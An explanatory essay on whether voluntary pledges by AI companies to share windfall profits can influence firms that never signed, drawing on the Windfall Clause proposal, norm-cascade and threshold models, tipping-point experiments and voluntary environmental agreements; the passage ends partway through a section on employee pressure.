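# Whether voluntary pledges to share AI's gains can bind firms that never signed

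## Sharing pledges and what it means to bind a firm that never signed

A sharing pledge is a public promise to give away part of any very large gains from artificial intelligence (AI), made before anyone knows who will earn them. Some economists think AI could eventually do most of the work that people now do for pay. If a handful of firms owned the AI systems, a large part of the world's income could go to their shareholders. Taxes and public ownership are the familiar remedies, but a company can adopt a sharing pledge without waiting for a government. A signatory is a company that has made a given pledge, and an outsider is a firm, person or state that could have made it but did not.

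Leading AI developers already say they work for everyone. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) lists three such statements. Google DeepMind's mission is to benefit humanity, OpenAI's charter declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gives humanity's long-term benefit as the company's public purpose. None of these statements includes an amount, a date or a recipient, so nobody could use them to show that a company had kept too much. A meaningful sharing pledge has to specify how much the company will give and when.

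### Why promise before anyone has won

A firm might sign early mostly because the promise is cheap while the profits are distant and unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, works through a deliberately simple case. A company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and has promised to give away about $488 billion of it each year. Discounting at 10% a year, and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, the report puts the present cost of that promise at about $650 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave roughly two thirds as much in cash. For a company already earning the $5 trillion, the same promise would have a present cost of about $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate, some 7,500 times the cost in 2019, and few boards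 would agree to it.

The timing of a pledge also matters in law. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may give company money away only if they reasonably believe that the gift serves the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options that later turned out to be worth billions. They found no modern American case of a court striking down a corporate gift. However, the only Delaware case on whether a gift's size was reasonable involved a gift to a museum of between 7% and 17% of a year's net income, and no judge has ruled on a gift of anything like a windfall.

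A different argument for promising early is about safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a shared prize to an existing mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Each firm in the model chooses how much safety to pay for. Safety slows a firm down, the fastest firm wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. How far firms cut corners depends on how badly they want a rival not to win, which the model expresses as "enmity", *e*, on a scale where 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When every firm knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, it settles on a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If all the firms have promised a share τ of the prize to good causes, losing hurts less, and *e* shrinks by the factor

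(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*),

where *d* measures, on the same scale, how little the firms value those causes. Take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. Without a pledge the winner's safety is 0.25. If everyone has pledged half the prize to causes with a *d* of 0.2, enmity drops to about 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of anything, but they show why a firm might want its competitors, and even itself, under such a promise before a leader emerges.

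A pledge signed by every firm except the winner yields nothing, and there are reasons to expect that the winner won't have signed. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, since directors owe a duty to shareholders. Investors may also prefer a company that has promised nothing, which would improve its odds of winning. As a remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the good causes in shares and letting new investors buy a class of stock with a prior claim on the profits. But if new investment is exempt from the obligation, a young company that raises most of its capital after signing could dilute its pledge to very little. They concede that if a pledge cannot avoid creating perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

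Bova and colleagues address the same gap. Firms that stay out of a pledge still benefit from it, so each firm has reason to let the others sign. They propose a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. No firm can then lose by signing first, but if even one refuses, the pledge binds no one.

### The windfall clause

The windfall clause proposed in the Oxford report is the most precise form of sharing pledge. It is a legally binding contract in which a firm commits a rising share of any profits that are large relative to the world economy. The signatory could be a company, a university or a state, as long as it builds or uses AI that could produce such profits, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies. The other party is a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the general good.

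A signatory owes a payment when its annual profit before income tax is large enough relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The trigger is relative because a profit that looks enormous now might look ordinary in a much richer world. The rates work like income tax bands. The first two columns below show the report's illustrative rates, which are meant as a proof of concept and not a firm proposal. The third column is calculated from the first two.

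| Annual profit as a share of world product | Rate on the profit inside the band | Total owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% of profit |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | About 18% of profit |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | About 47% of profit |

Consider a firm whose profit equals 2% of world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%:

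(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209% of world product,

or a little over a tenth of its profit. In dollars, take world product as a round $120 trillion, which is near its present size. The firm earns $2.4 trillion. The first $120 billion is free, the next $1.08 trillion costs it $10.8 billion, and the last $1.2 trillion costs it $240 billion, for a total of about $251 billion a year.

Nearly all of that comes from the third band, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the "windfall". They found no firm in history whose profits would have reached it. On their figures for 2018, Apple earned about 0.06% of world product and would have owed nothing, while Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the second band. The rate rises from 1% to 20% in the third band, but only on profit above the line, so a signatory always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second band are meant to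 get a signatory used to paying, give the distributor practice while the stakes are low, and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never intended to be bound.

An American court would probably enforce the clause, according to the report's analysis. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as publicising the signatory's gift, the clause is an ordinary contract, and even a bare promise to a charity can bind when others could be expected to rely on it. A careful drafter can also stop a signatory from hiding profits in related companies by making the clause cover the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary. If the signatory sells its AI business to an outsider, the sale price counts as profit. But the contract binds only those who sign it, so a rival that never signed owes the distributor nothing, however much it earns. A signatory with trillions of dollars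 at stake might also be able to defeat enforcement altogether, a risk that O'Keefe and colleagues admit they can reduce but not remove.

No frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause as designed. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025. The question resolved No, and no signing has come to light since. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the workings of the wealth-sharing offers of 2026 as largely unsettled. Of these offers, the closest to a windfall clause is the fund in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which grows with the company's value. But that growth is at the board's discretion and the company owns the fund,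 so no outside creditor could sue Anthropic for the money.

### Four ways to bind an outsider

If a contract binds only its signatories, something else must bind a firm that never signed. A social norm might. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they expect most people in their reference group to follow it (the empirical expectation) and to think one ought to follow it (the normative expectation). This condition separates a norm from a habit or a private conviction. Someone who gives to charity regardless of what the neighbours do or think is not following a norm in this sense.

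This definition is hard to apply to large AI profits. The reference group is small, perhaps half a dozen rival developers and their investors, and a company can always decide that its true peers are others. The empirical expectation is even harder to establish, because no developer has yet had a windfall to share. Until one does, competitors can observe only signatures and announcements. The clause's 1% band would help by producing visible payments early, though at today's gross world product even those would begin only once a company's annual profit passed $120 billion.

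A norm is only part of what "binding" might mean. Other firms' pledges can affect a firm that never signed in four ways, some much stronger than others.

The weakest way a pledge can influence a firm that never signed is through copying. A company sees that a rival's pledge has pleased staff or calmed legislators, and it sets up something similar on its own terms. It may pay out real money, but it can stop when the payments grow, which is when they matter most.

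Next, the outsider may feel obliged to explain itself when reporters, employees and members of parliament ask why it has no pledge. An explanation takes little effort and shares none of the firm's gains, but it is useful evidence of a norm, because people seldom demand reasons for breaking a rule that they do not hold. A firm that starts giving reasons has probably noticed the normative expectation, whether or not it means to comply.

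Others can also penalize a firm for not signing. Recruits and customers can go elsewhere, and a government can buy from a competitor. O'Keefe and colleagues list the matching rewards for signing, including goodwill, easier hiring and a lower risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. A reward for signatories is a relative penalty for everyone else. They cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, but that figure may not apply to AI researchers, because several rich companies are bidding for them. The bigger difficulty is scale. The firm in the worked example saves $251 billion a year by staying out, so a penalty would have to be about that large to change its mind, and higher recruitment costs would be much smaller. Penalties may work much better earlier, while the expected cost of signing is still small.

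Legal duty, the last case, is the only one that binds an outsider in the strict sense. A legislature can tax windfall profits or make sharing a condition of doing business, whether or not a firm has pledged anything. But the state must have power over the company, and it will tend to spend the proceeds on its own citizens, which is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues give for wanting a private and global arrangement alongside taxation. A generous firm that copies the pledge voluntarily could also easily give more than a weak tax would collect.

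### Uptake and diffusion

The obvious measure of a pledge's success is uptake, the number of signatories. Norm diffusion is the spread of the expected conduct itself, including among firms that never sign. The two can diverge completely, as the clause's own rates show.

If ten AI companies signed the windfall clause in one year, each with profits below 0.1% of world product, uptake would rise from zero to ten, but none of them would owe anything or have to act differently. If an eleventh company refused to sign, went on to earn profits equal to 2% of world product, and gave away a tenth of them every year because its staff and several governments had come to expect it, it would share about $240 billion a year without adding to uptake.

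A pledge can spread this way only if other firms hear about it and feel drawn to follow it, and legal advice may discourage signatories from promoting it. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of how to draft the clause under English law, advises signatories against loudly publicising their status or encouraging other developers to join, because doing so might breach competition law. A company that followed this advice would keep its own promise but do very little to spread it. The risk looks smaller in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint efforts at social responsibility need not harm competition.

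Diffusion is also harder to credit to a pledge than uptake is, because a firm that never signed may share its gains for other reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a typical Fortune 500 company, one of the largest American firms by revenue, was already giving about 1% of its profits to charity when they wrote. That matches the rate in the clause's second band, but no windfall clause prompted the giving.

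## The view that pledges can start a norm cascade

Without a law, the best hope of influencing firms that never signed is that early pledges change what everyone expects of a successful AI company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a norm for this purpose in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that could outperform people at almost every mental task. His "common good principle" holds that people should develop such machines only to benefit everyone and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals.

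Bostrom wanted people to state the principle early because a norm takes time to become entrenched. Individuals and companies working on AI could adopt it first, as a voluntary moral commitment. Others could endorse it later, and governments could eventually write it into laws and treaties. He suggested that a company might honour the principle by promising to distribute all its profits above a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. States could make a similar promise about any share of the world economy above, say, 90%.

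He accepted that the first wording would be vague and that someone would later have to turn it into specific, verifiable requirements. The developers' mission statements already come close to the vague version. The hope is that a few companies will adopt a specific version and set off a norm cascade, in which adoption spreads rapidly because each company that adopts makes the next more likely to follow.

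### How norms have spread among states

Research on international politics describes in detail how this can happen. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong ideas about proper conduct, try to persuade a first group of states. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted a treaty to protect medical staff and the wounded in war. If enough states agree, a cascade follows, in which governments imitate one another and the early adopters press the rest to join. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the conduct for granted and few still debate it, as with women's right to vote.

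The spread of women's suffrage also shows how sharply the pace of adoption can change. Campaigners took more than 80 years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 until 1930, to win over the first twenty countries, but about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, some governments acted without such pressure. An AI company would be behaving like those later governments if it adopted a sharing pledge because its rivals had, even though its own staff and investors had never asked for one.

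Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip into a cascade before about a third of states have adopted them. In 1930, the twenty states that had adopted women's suffrage were roughly a third of all states. In May 1997, 60 states, also about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by that December, 124 states had joined the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a tentative hypothesis and note that nobody has a theory of why norms tip when they do. Two matching cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and many norms never reach a tipping point.

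Who adopts a norm matters, as well as how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the land-mine ban because they produced mines, but a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as many respected South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a cascade does not need every critical state. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

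This is encouraging for the cascade view, but the land-mine treaty could succeed without changing the conduct of holdouts. Each country that gives up mines prevents some injuries, so a ban does a lot of good even without the United States. A sharing pledge raises no money without the eventual winner, so if that firm has not signed, the norm has to change its conduct.

The treaty did influence the United States somewhat, even though it refused to join. American officials felt they had to explain why they still needed mines in South Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that they would not have done so without a norm. The political scientist Margarita Petrova makes a stronger claim about land mines and about cluster munitions, which a 2008 convention banned. She argues that norms can take off because great powers oppose them, not merely despite their opposition. A dominant AI company that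 refused to share might likewise help campaigners unite everyone else. That would strengthen the norm, but campaigners would still need a way to obtain a share of the company's profits.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments conform to a spreading norm because they want legitimacy, belonging, and esteem, and they expect states that feel insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. By the same logic, a young AI company that needs the trust of regulators and recruits should be easier to win over than one that already dominates the market.

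They also review what makes a norm likely to spread. Clear, specific rules seem to spread more easily than ambiguous ones, which favours a pledge with rates and dates over a promise to benefit humanity. Norms of equal legal opportunity also spread well, as do norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the link between the act and the injury is short. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point. A sharing pledge can appeal to fairness, but a company that keeps its profits does not injure anyone so directly.

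Professional training is one route to internalisation. Doctors, soldiers and economists learn their profession's values along with its techniques. If lawyers and investors came to regard a sharing clause as a standard part of founding an AI company, new firms might adopt one without much thought, and early enough that the promise would still cost them little.

### Hidden opinions

Cascades can be fast when many people already secretly want a change. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described how people often express opinions they do not hold because they fear disapproval, and how each person's silence makes the others feel more alone.

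In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, Sunstein (1996) used Kuran's idea to argue that social arrangements can be much more fragile than they look. A norm entrepreneur who speaks out makes it easier for the next person to do so. If enough people join in, those who still follow the old norm start to face disapproval. Sunstein suggests that something like this happened with the attack on apartheid and the fall of communism.

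Some AI executives may privately believe that no company should keep trillions of dollars but say nothing for fear of alarming investors. If so, one credible signature could encourage several more. However, AI companies already say publicly that they work for humanity, so their leaders may have more reason to hide a reluctance to share. Sunstein's argument would then work in reverse. The first company to abandon its pledge would make it easier for others to do the same, and the norm could collapse as quickly as it spread.

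### Ten firms and one missing step

A cascade can fail at the first step even if most firms are willing to sign under some conditions. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why by giving each member of a group an adoption threshold, the number or share of others that must act before that member will. At this threshold, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that member. Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but the reasoning also applies to ten AI firms deciding whether to sign a pledge.

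Suppose each of ten firms will sign a pledge once a certain number of others have, and call that number its threshold. The first firm's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first firm signs, which is enough for the second. Their two signatures are enough for the third, and eventually all ten sign. If the second firm's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first firm would still sign, but every other firm would be waiting for at least two signatures, so none would follow.

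The table below adds a third group, in which nine firms are as willing as in the first group and the tenth will never sign. A threshold of 10 in the table means "never".

| Adoption thresholds of the ten firms | Average threshold | Firms that sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 4.6 | 9 |

The last two groups have the same average reluctance, yet one produces a single signature and the other produces nine, so average reluctance does not predict how many firms sign. A campaigner with limited time would do better to look for the firm that might follow the first signatory than to make all ten firms slightly less reluctant.

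Granovetter's general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and joining stops once *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second group above, one signature makes *r* equal to 0.1. Only a tenth of the firms have a threshold that low, and that tenth has already signed.

The result also holds when thresholds are unevenly spaced. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people end up joining until the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average is unchanged.

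It is risky to infer what firms want from whether they sign a pledge. No frontier developer is known to have signed a windfall clause, which could mean that all of them dislike the idea, or that several would happily sign second or third but none will sign first. Likewise, ten signatures might come from one enthusiast and nine followers who would leave if the others did.

Granovetter also let people give extra weight to what their friends did, much as an AI company might pay more attention to its closest rival than to the rest of the industry. In his simulations, this seldom restarted a stalled cascade. With thresholds like those in the table's second row, but for 100 people, the number who joined rarely exceeded five or ten. But almost any pattern of friendships could disrupt the complete cascade, and the most common result was again a single participant.

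### Tipping points in the laboratory

Granovetter's model takes people's thresholds as given. More recently, researchers have watched conventions change in small experimental groups. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members of a group at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and asked both people to name it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own partners' choices, but each group soon settled on a single name.

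The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates, who kept pushing a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, the one that switched had just one more confederate than the one that didn't. Centola and colleagues warn that the tipping point can differ from 25%, depending on the setting and on how many past encounters people take into account.

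If the figure did apply to ten AI firms, three committed signatories would be enough to start a cascade. But the confederates were effective because they never gave in, and companies can change their minds. A firm bound by a windfall clause would be more like a confederate than a firm that had only issued a press release.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups whose members had come to dislike their own norm. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, a student chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Over time, a growing number of students would have earned more from green. But two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for the person whose colour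 was less popular in the group, so the first students to switch paid the most.

The researchers could calculate when following would become worthwhile. Let *b* be the extra reward for choosing the colour one prefers, and *p* the largest penalty for standing out. A student who does not expect to influence anyone else should switch to green once the share choosing it reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × (*b*/*p*).

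When the reward was 14% of the penalty, this tipping point was 43%, and none of the six groups abandoned blue. A larger reward lowered the tipping point to 30%, and all six groups changed. A smaller penalty lowered it to 23%, and five of six changed. The model predicted that groups would succeed if the tipping point was below about 35% and fail if it was higher, which was right for 23 of the 24 groups used to test it. That 35% is roughly the highest tipping point a group could reach without help, not the share of early adopters needed to start a cascade.

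The remaining six of those 24 groups set their own penalties for nonconformity. They could have set them low, but they chose penalties that put the average tipping point at 40%, and only one group changed. Students who had just lost money from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty.

Information helped more. Andreoni and colleagues kept the tipping point at 43% but polled some groups about which colour they preferred, and told others what most people in similar groups wanted. Nine of these 12 groups abandoned blue, though *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' later summary, gives the number as ten. Students already knew roughly how preferences would shift, so the poll probably worked by persuading them that others were about to act. A confidential poll asking AI companies whether they would sign if three or four others did might have a similar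 effect.

Rewarding leaders was less effective. When the researchers offered a bonus to the four students who had chosen the eventual winning colour for longest, every group had some early movers, but only three of six groups changed. The bonus did not encourage the slightly more cautious students whom the leaders needed as followers. Similarly, praise for the first company to sign a pledge may not persuade a second to sign.

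### From a cheap convention to a costly promise

These experiments involved many people choosing between conventions that cost little to adopt. Frontier AI has only a few firms, and a sharing pledge could eventually cost one of them a fortune. In the naming game, people gained by matching their partners and had no financial reason to prefer either name. A company does not gain in the same way from matching its rivals' generosity, and it may do best if they give their profits away while it keeps its own.

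The formula from the colour experiment suggests how much this matters, although the researchers tested it only where change would benefit people. If adopting the new norm has a net cost, *c*, the tipping point is 0.5 + 0.5 × (*c*/*p*), where *p* is the largest penalty for standing alone. That is always above half. The Oxford report estimates that an early promise now costs about $650 million. If the largest penalty is worth $2 billion to a firm, the tipping point is about 66%, so seven of ten firms would have to sign before a purely self-interested firm followed. If the cost rose to $2 billion, no number of signatures would be enough. The $2 billion penalty is only an illustration, but for a firm that already owed $251 billion a year under the clause, no plausible disapproval would come close to outweighing the cost.

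This supports Bostrom's case for starting early, because signing becomes harder to encourage as a windfall approaches. It also suggests that a cascade needs a penalty for refusing to sign, whether public disapproval or a credible threat of regulation. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a threshold model of environmental norms. High costs and widespread self-interest make tipping less likely, and the same campaign can start a cascade in one population, have little effect in another and provoke a backlash in a third.

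Supporters of the cascade view can reply that a small industry helps because everyone can watch each firm closely. Participants in the naming game did not know how large their group was. Any technology reporter can name the leading AI developers, and campaigners can publish a list of signatories, as the Giving Pledge does for billionaires who promise to give away most of their wealth. Each signatory is also a larger share of the group when there are only ten firms.

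The colour experiment gives this reply some support. In one condition, the groups had only ten students, who each judged by the overall numbers. Three of these six groups abandoned blue, compared with none of the six larger groups that had the same tipping point. The sample is small, and the change took so long that the small groups earned less on average than those in any other condition.

Instant information about everyone's choices did not by itself help groups change. When Andreoni and colleagues gave it to students, only one of six groups changed, and students made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline groups. Would-be leaders were probably discouraged because they could see at once that almost everyone was still choosing blue. A public list of pledges with only one signatory could discourage AI companies in the same way.

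In a model by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), a norm that a few fanatics supported and most people opposed could spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone was connected to everyone else. The leading AI developers all watch one another, so if most of them firmly oppose sharing, a few enthusiasts are unlikely to get the rest to share. Close observation does more to help a pledge spread if most firms would accept one as long as they did not have to go first.

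Many international treaties address that problem by taking effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them. A sharing pledge could likewise take effect at the fourth signature, so that no company would have to bear the cost alone. A single refusal would not stop this version, unlike the pledge that Bova and colleagues proposed, which requires every competitor to join. But it would bind only the firms that had signed, and a leading developer that expected to win could still stay out.

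## The view that pressure and law, more than approval, bind outsiders

On a second view of how pledges work, a leading developer's refusal to sign matters less than it seems, because the pledge gives other people a standard to enforce. If several companies have promised a fifth of any profit above 1% of world product, employees elsewhere can ask their managers to match it, customers and investors can compare firms against it, and legislators can copy the rates into a bill. On this view, an outsider that disagrees with the pledge will still share its gains if refusing would hurt it more than sharing.

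A pledge with three signatories might therefore matter even if it doesn't start a cascade that changes what the industry considers normal, because campaigners could adopt it as their demand or a tax committee could use it as a first draft. But to bind an outsider, someone must have power over it and be willing to use that power against a very rich company.

### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

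The best-developed models of this kind come from environmental economics. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modeled a polluting firm that bargains with a regulator while a legislature may pass a stricter rule. The firm compares the cost of a voluntary deal with the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by its chance of passing. If the law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm should accept any deal that costs less than 40. If the chance falls to 10%, it should accept only deals that cost less than 10.

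The regulator likewise rejects any deal that would achieve less than it expects from waiting for the law. Where the parties settle between those limits depends on who has more bargaining power. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach a deal that suits both, and that the firm generally cleans up more as the law becomes more likely. A company that seems generous may therefore just be acting on a sensible estimate of what a legislature would otherwise take.

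In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled where the threat of a law comes from. In their model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Members of the public then decide whether to bear the cost of organising for a law. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Firms can prevent this by cleaning up just enough that organising is no longer worth the cost. Suppose the public would gain 50 from a law and organising costs 20. Once voluntary action has delivered slightly more than 30 of the 50, the remaining gain is less than the cost of organising, so people don't organise. If organising costs only 5, firms have to deliver more than 45.

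A precise sharing pledge could make it easier for campaigners to organise, because they would no longer have to design and defend a standard from scratch. An outsider would then have to do more to keep the public from organising. In the same model, pledges could also remove the demand for a law altogether, which would benefit outsiders.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases more where membership was higher. This is reasonable support for the model, but members of conservation groups also work for local companies and buy from them, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole effect.

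Unlike disapproval, the threat of a tax grows with the firm's profits, which is a large advantage. The outsider that saves $251 billion a year by staying out of the windfall clause would face an expected cost of $288 billion a year from a 40% chance of a 30% tax on its $2.4 trillion profit. It would do better to pay the $251 billion if that removed the risk. The tax rate and the probability are invented for illustration.

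However, a firm can also try to make the law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) extends this kind of model so that lobbying determines the probability of the law. For the firm above, cutting the chance of the tax from 40% to 10% would be worth $216 billion a year. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, became the largest known donor of the 2026 midterm elections by giving more than $276 million in about three months, according to *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Chapman, 2026). That is roughly an eighth of 1% of $216 billion. Musk was trying to preserve Republican majorities in Congress, not to defeat a windfall tax, but the comparison shows that a firm with a windfall could fight such a tax by spending very little of what it stood to save.

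### Ten firms facing one law

The calculation is less favourable when the law threatens a whole industry. Suppose a law would cost each of ten firms 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, while a pledge costs each signatory 30. If all ten sign and this prevents the law, each pays 30 instead of an expected 40, a total saving of 100 for the industry.

Now suppose that each signature reduces the chance that the law passes by 4 percentage points. The table shows the expected cost to each kind of firm as more firms sign.

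| Firms that sign | Chance of the law | Cost to each signatory | Cost to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | 40 | 400 |
| 1 | 36% | 66 | 36 | 390 |
| 5 | 20% | 50 | 20 | 350 |
| 9 | 4% | 34 | 4 | 310 |
| 10 | 0% | 30 | – | 300 |

Each signature costs the signing firm 30 and takes 4 off the expected bill of each of the ten firms, saving the industry 40. But the signing firm receives only 4 of that 40, so signing leaves it 26 worse off, however many others have signed. When nine firms have signed, the tenth can pay 30 to join them or face an expected cost of 4 by staying out.

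The outcome changes if legislators drop the bill once a fixed number of firms, say seven, have signed, and fewer signatures make no difference. After six firms have signed, the seventh can remove an expected cost of 40 by paying 30, so it joins. The other three pay nothing. It is also possible that nobody signs, because a firm acting alone would pay 30 and still face the law.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, analyzed a similar case with two identical polluters. Each emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. If both cooperate, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one does, it must cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the other cuts nothing and still earns $100. Under the tax, each would keep only $64, so one firm has reason to make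 all the cuts even if it resents the other. In their fuller model with many firms, some generally take part, the rest benefit without contributing, and the industry still meets its target.

This works for pollution because one polluter can make up for another by cutting more. A sharing pledge lacks that feature, since nine AI companies with modest profits cannot hand over the tenth company's trillions. A legislature that wants that money has to direct its threat at the likely winner and judge that company by its own conduct, not by how many of its rivals have signed.

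A single dominant winner could not hide behind other firms, because its own decision to share or not would largely determine whether voters still wanted a tax. The danger for legislators is negotiating one standard with the whole industry before a winner emerges. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) describes a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm most hostile to regulation essentially determines what a regulator can get from a group of firms. If that holds for AI, talks that include the most reluctant developer could produce a weaker standard than the willing ones would have accepted on their own.

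### Why signatories might lobby for a law

A firm that has signed has its own reason to want a law, because it pays 30 while its rivals pay nothing. A law that required 30 from everyone would remove the rivals' advantage without adding to the signatory's costs. If that brought the signatory extra business worth 5, it should be willing to spend up to 5 on lobbying. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Lyon, one of the economists behind the public-pressure model, has described how firms with strong environmental records can use the state's coercive power to pursue it.

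Some firms may even want a stricter rule than the one they already follow. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, modelled an industry whose firms differ in productivity and can lobby for or against regulation. Regulation raises running costs and fixed costs, which less productive firms find harder to bear. If some of them leave the market, the more productive ones can gain enough customers to come out ahead. A large company's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of public spirit, although the regulation may still be a good idea.

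The political scientist David Vogel described the best-known example in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to redesign their cars. After paying for that, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to want their competitors to meet them. Vogel used the term "California effect" for the way a large, strict market raises standards elsewhere.

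The California effect seems to be narrower than its name suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what American states' industries spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found at best a minor role for California. One plausible reason is that a car built to California's standard still meets it when driven elsewhere, while a factory in Ohio can sell to Californians without reducing its own pollution.

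Sharing profits is more like the chimney than the car, because an AI service works the same way whether or not its owner gives away a fifth of the profits. A company therefore saves no engineering effort by having one policy for every market. A tax on profits above a high threshold doesn't make it more expensive to serve the next customer, so the signatory's rivals would have little reason to raise their prices. The tax would help the signatory mainly when it raises money, because investors would no longer have a reason to prefer a company that had promised nothing.

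A government with a large market could recreate the conditions of the car standard by requiring firms that sell there to share their gains from AI, much as the European Union's AI rules already apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The firms most likely to lobby for this would be those that think they are losing the race, since they would expect to pay very little. But they may also have the least money and influence to lobby with.

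### How employees changed corporate benefits

Employees can put pressure on a company that never signed well before any law exists, because the company depends on them daily and finds the best of them hard to replace. The clearest record of what they can achieve comes from health insurance for same-sex partners in the United States. Employers there often insure an employee's spouse, but same-sex partners went without this coverage when they could not marry in most of the country.

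No major corporation offered this insurance in 1990. By early 2004, more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did, or about 40%. By June 2006, 253 did, or 51%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Gay Rights Group Proclaims Workplace Milestone* (2006). *Working It Out*, a study of the 1,000 largest American companies, found that most of those that adopted the benefit had first faced pressure from groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees.

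In *Effects of Movements and Opportunities*, Chuang, Church and Hu measured the influence of these groups more closely. In one example, Alice McKeage and Rob Matras came out to their employer, Ford, in 1994 and asked for the same recognition it gave other employee groups. Ford had an official gay employees' group within a year. Across the Fortune 500, companies with such a group adopted partner benefits faster than those without one. State laws and the moral tone of the national press made little difference.

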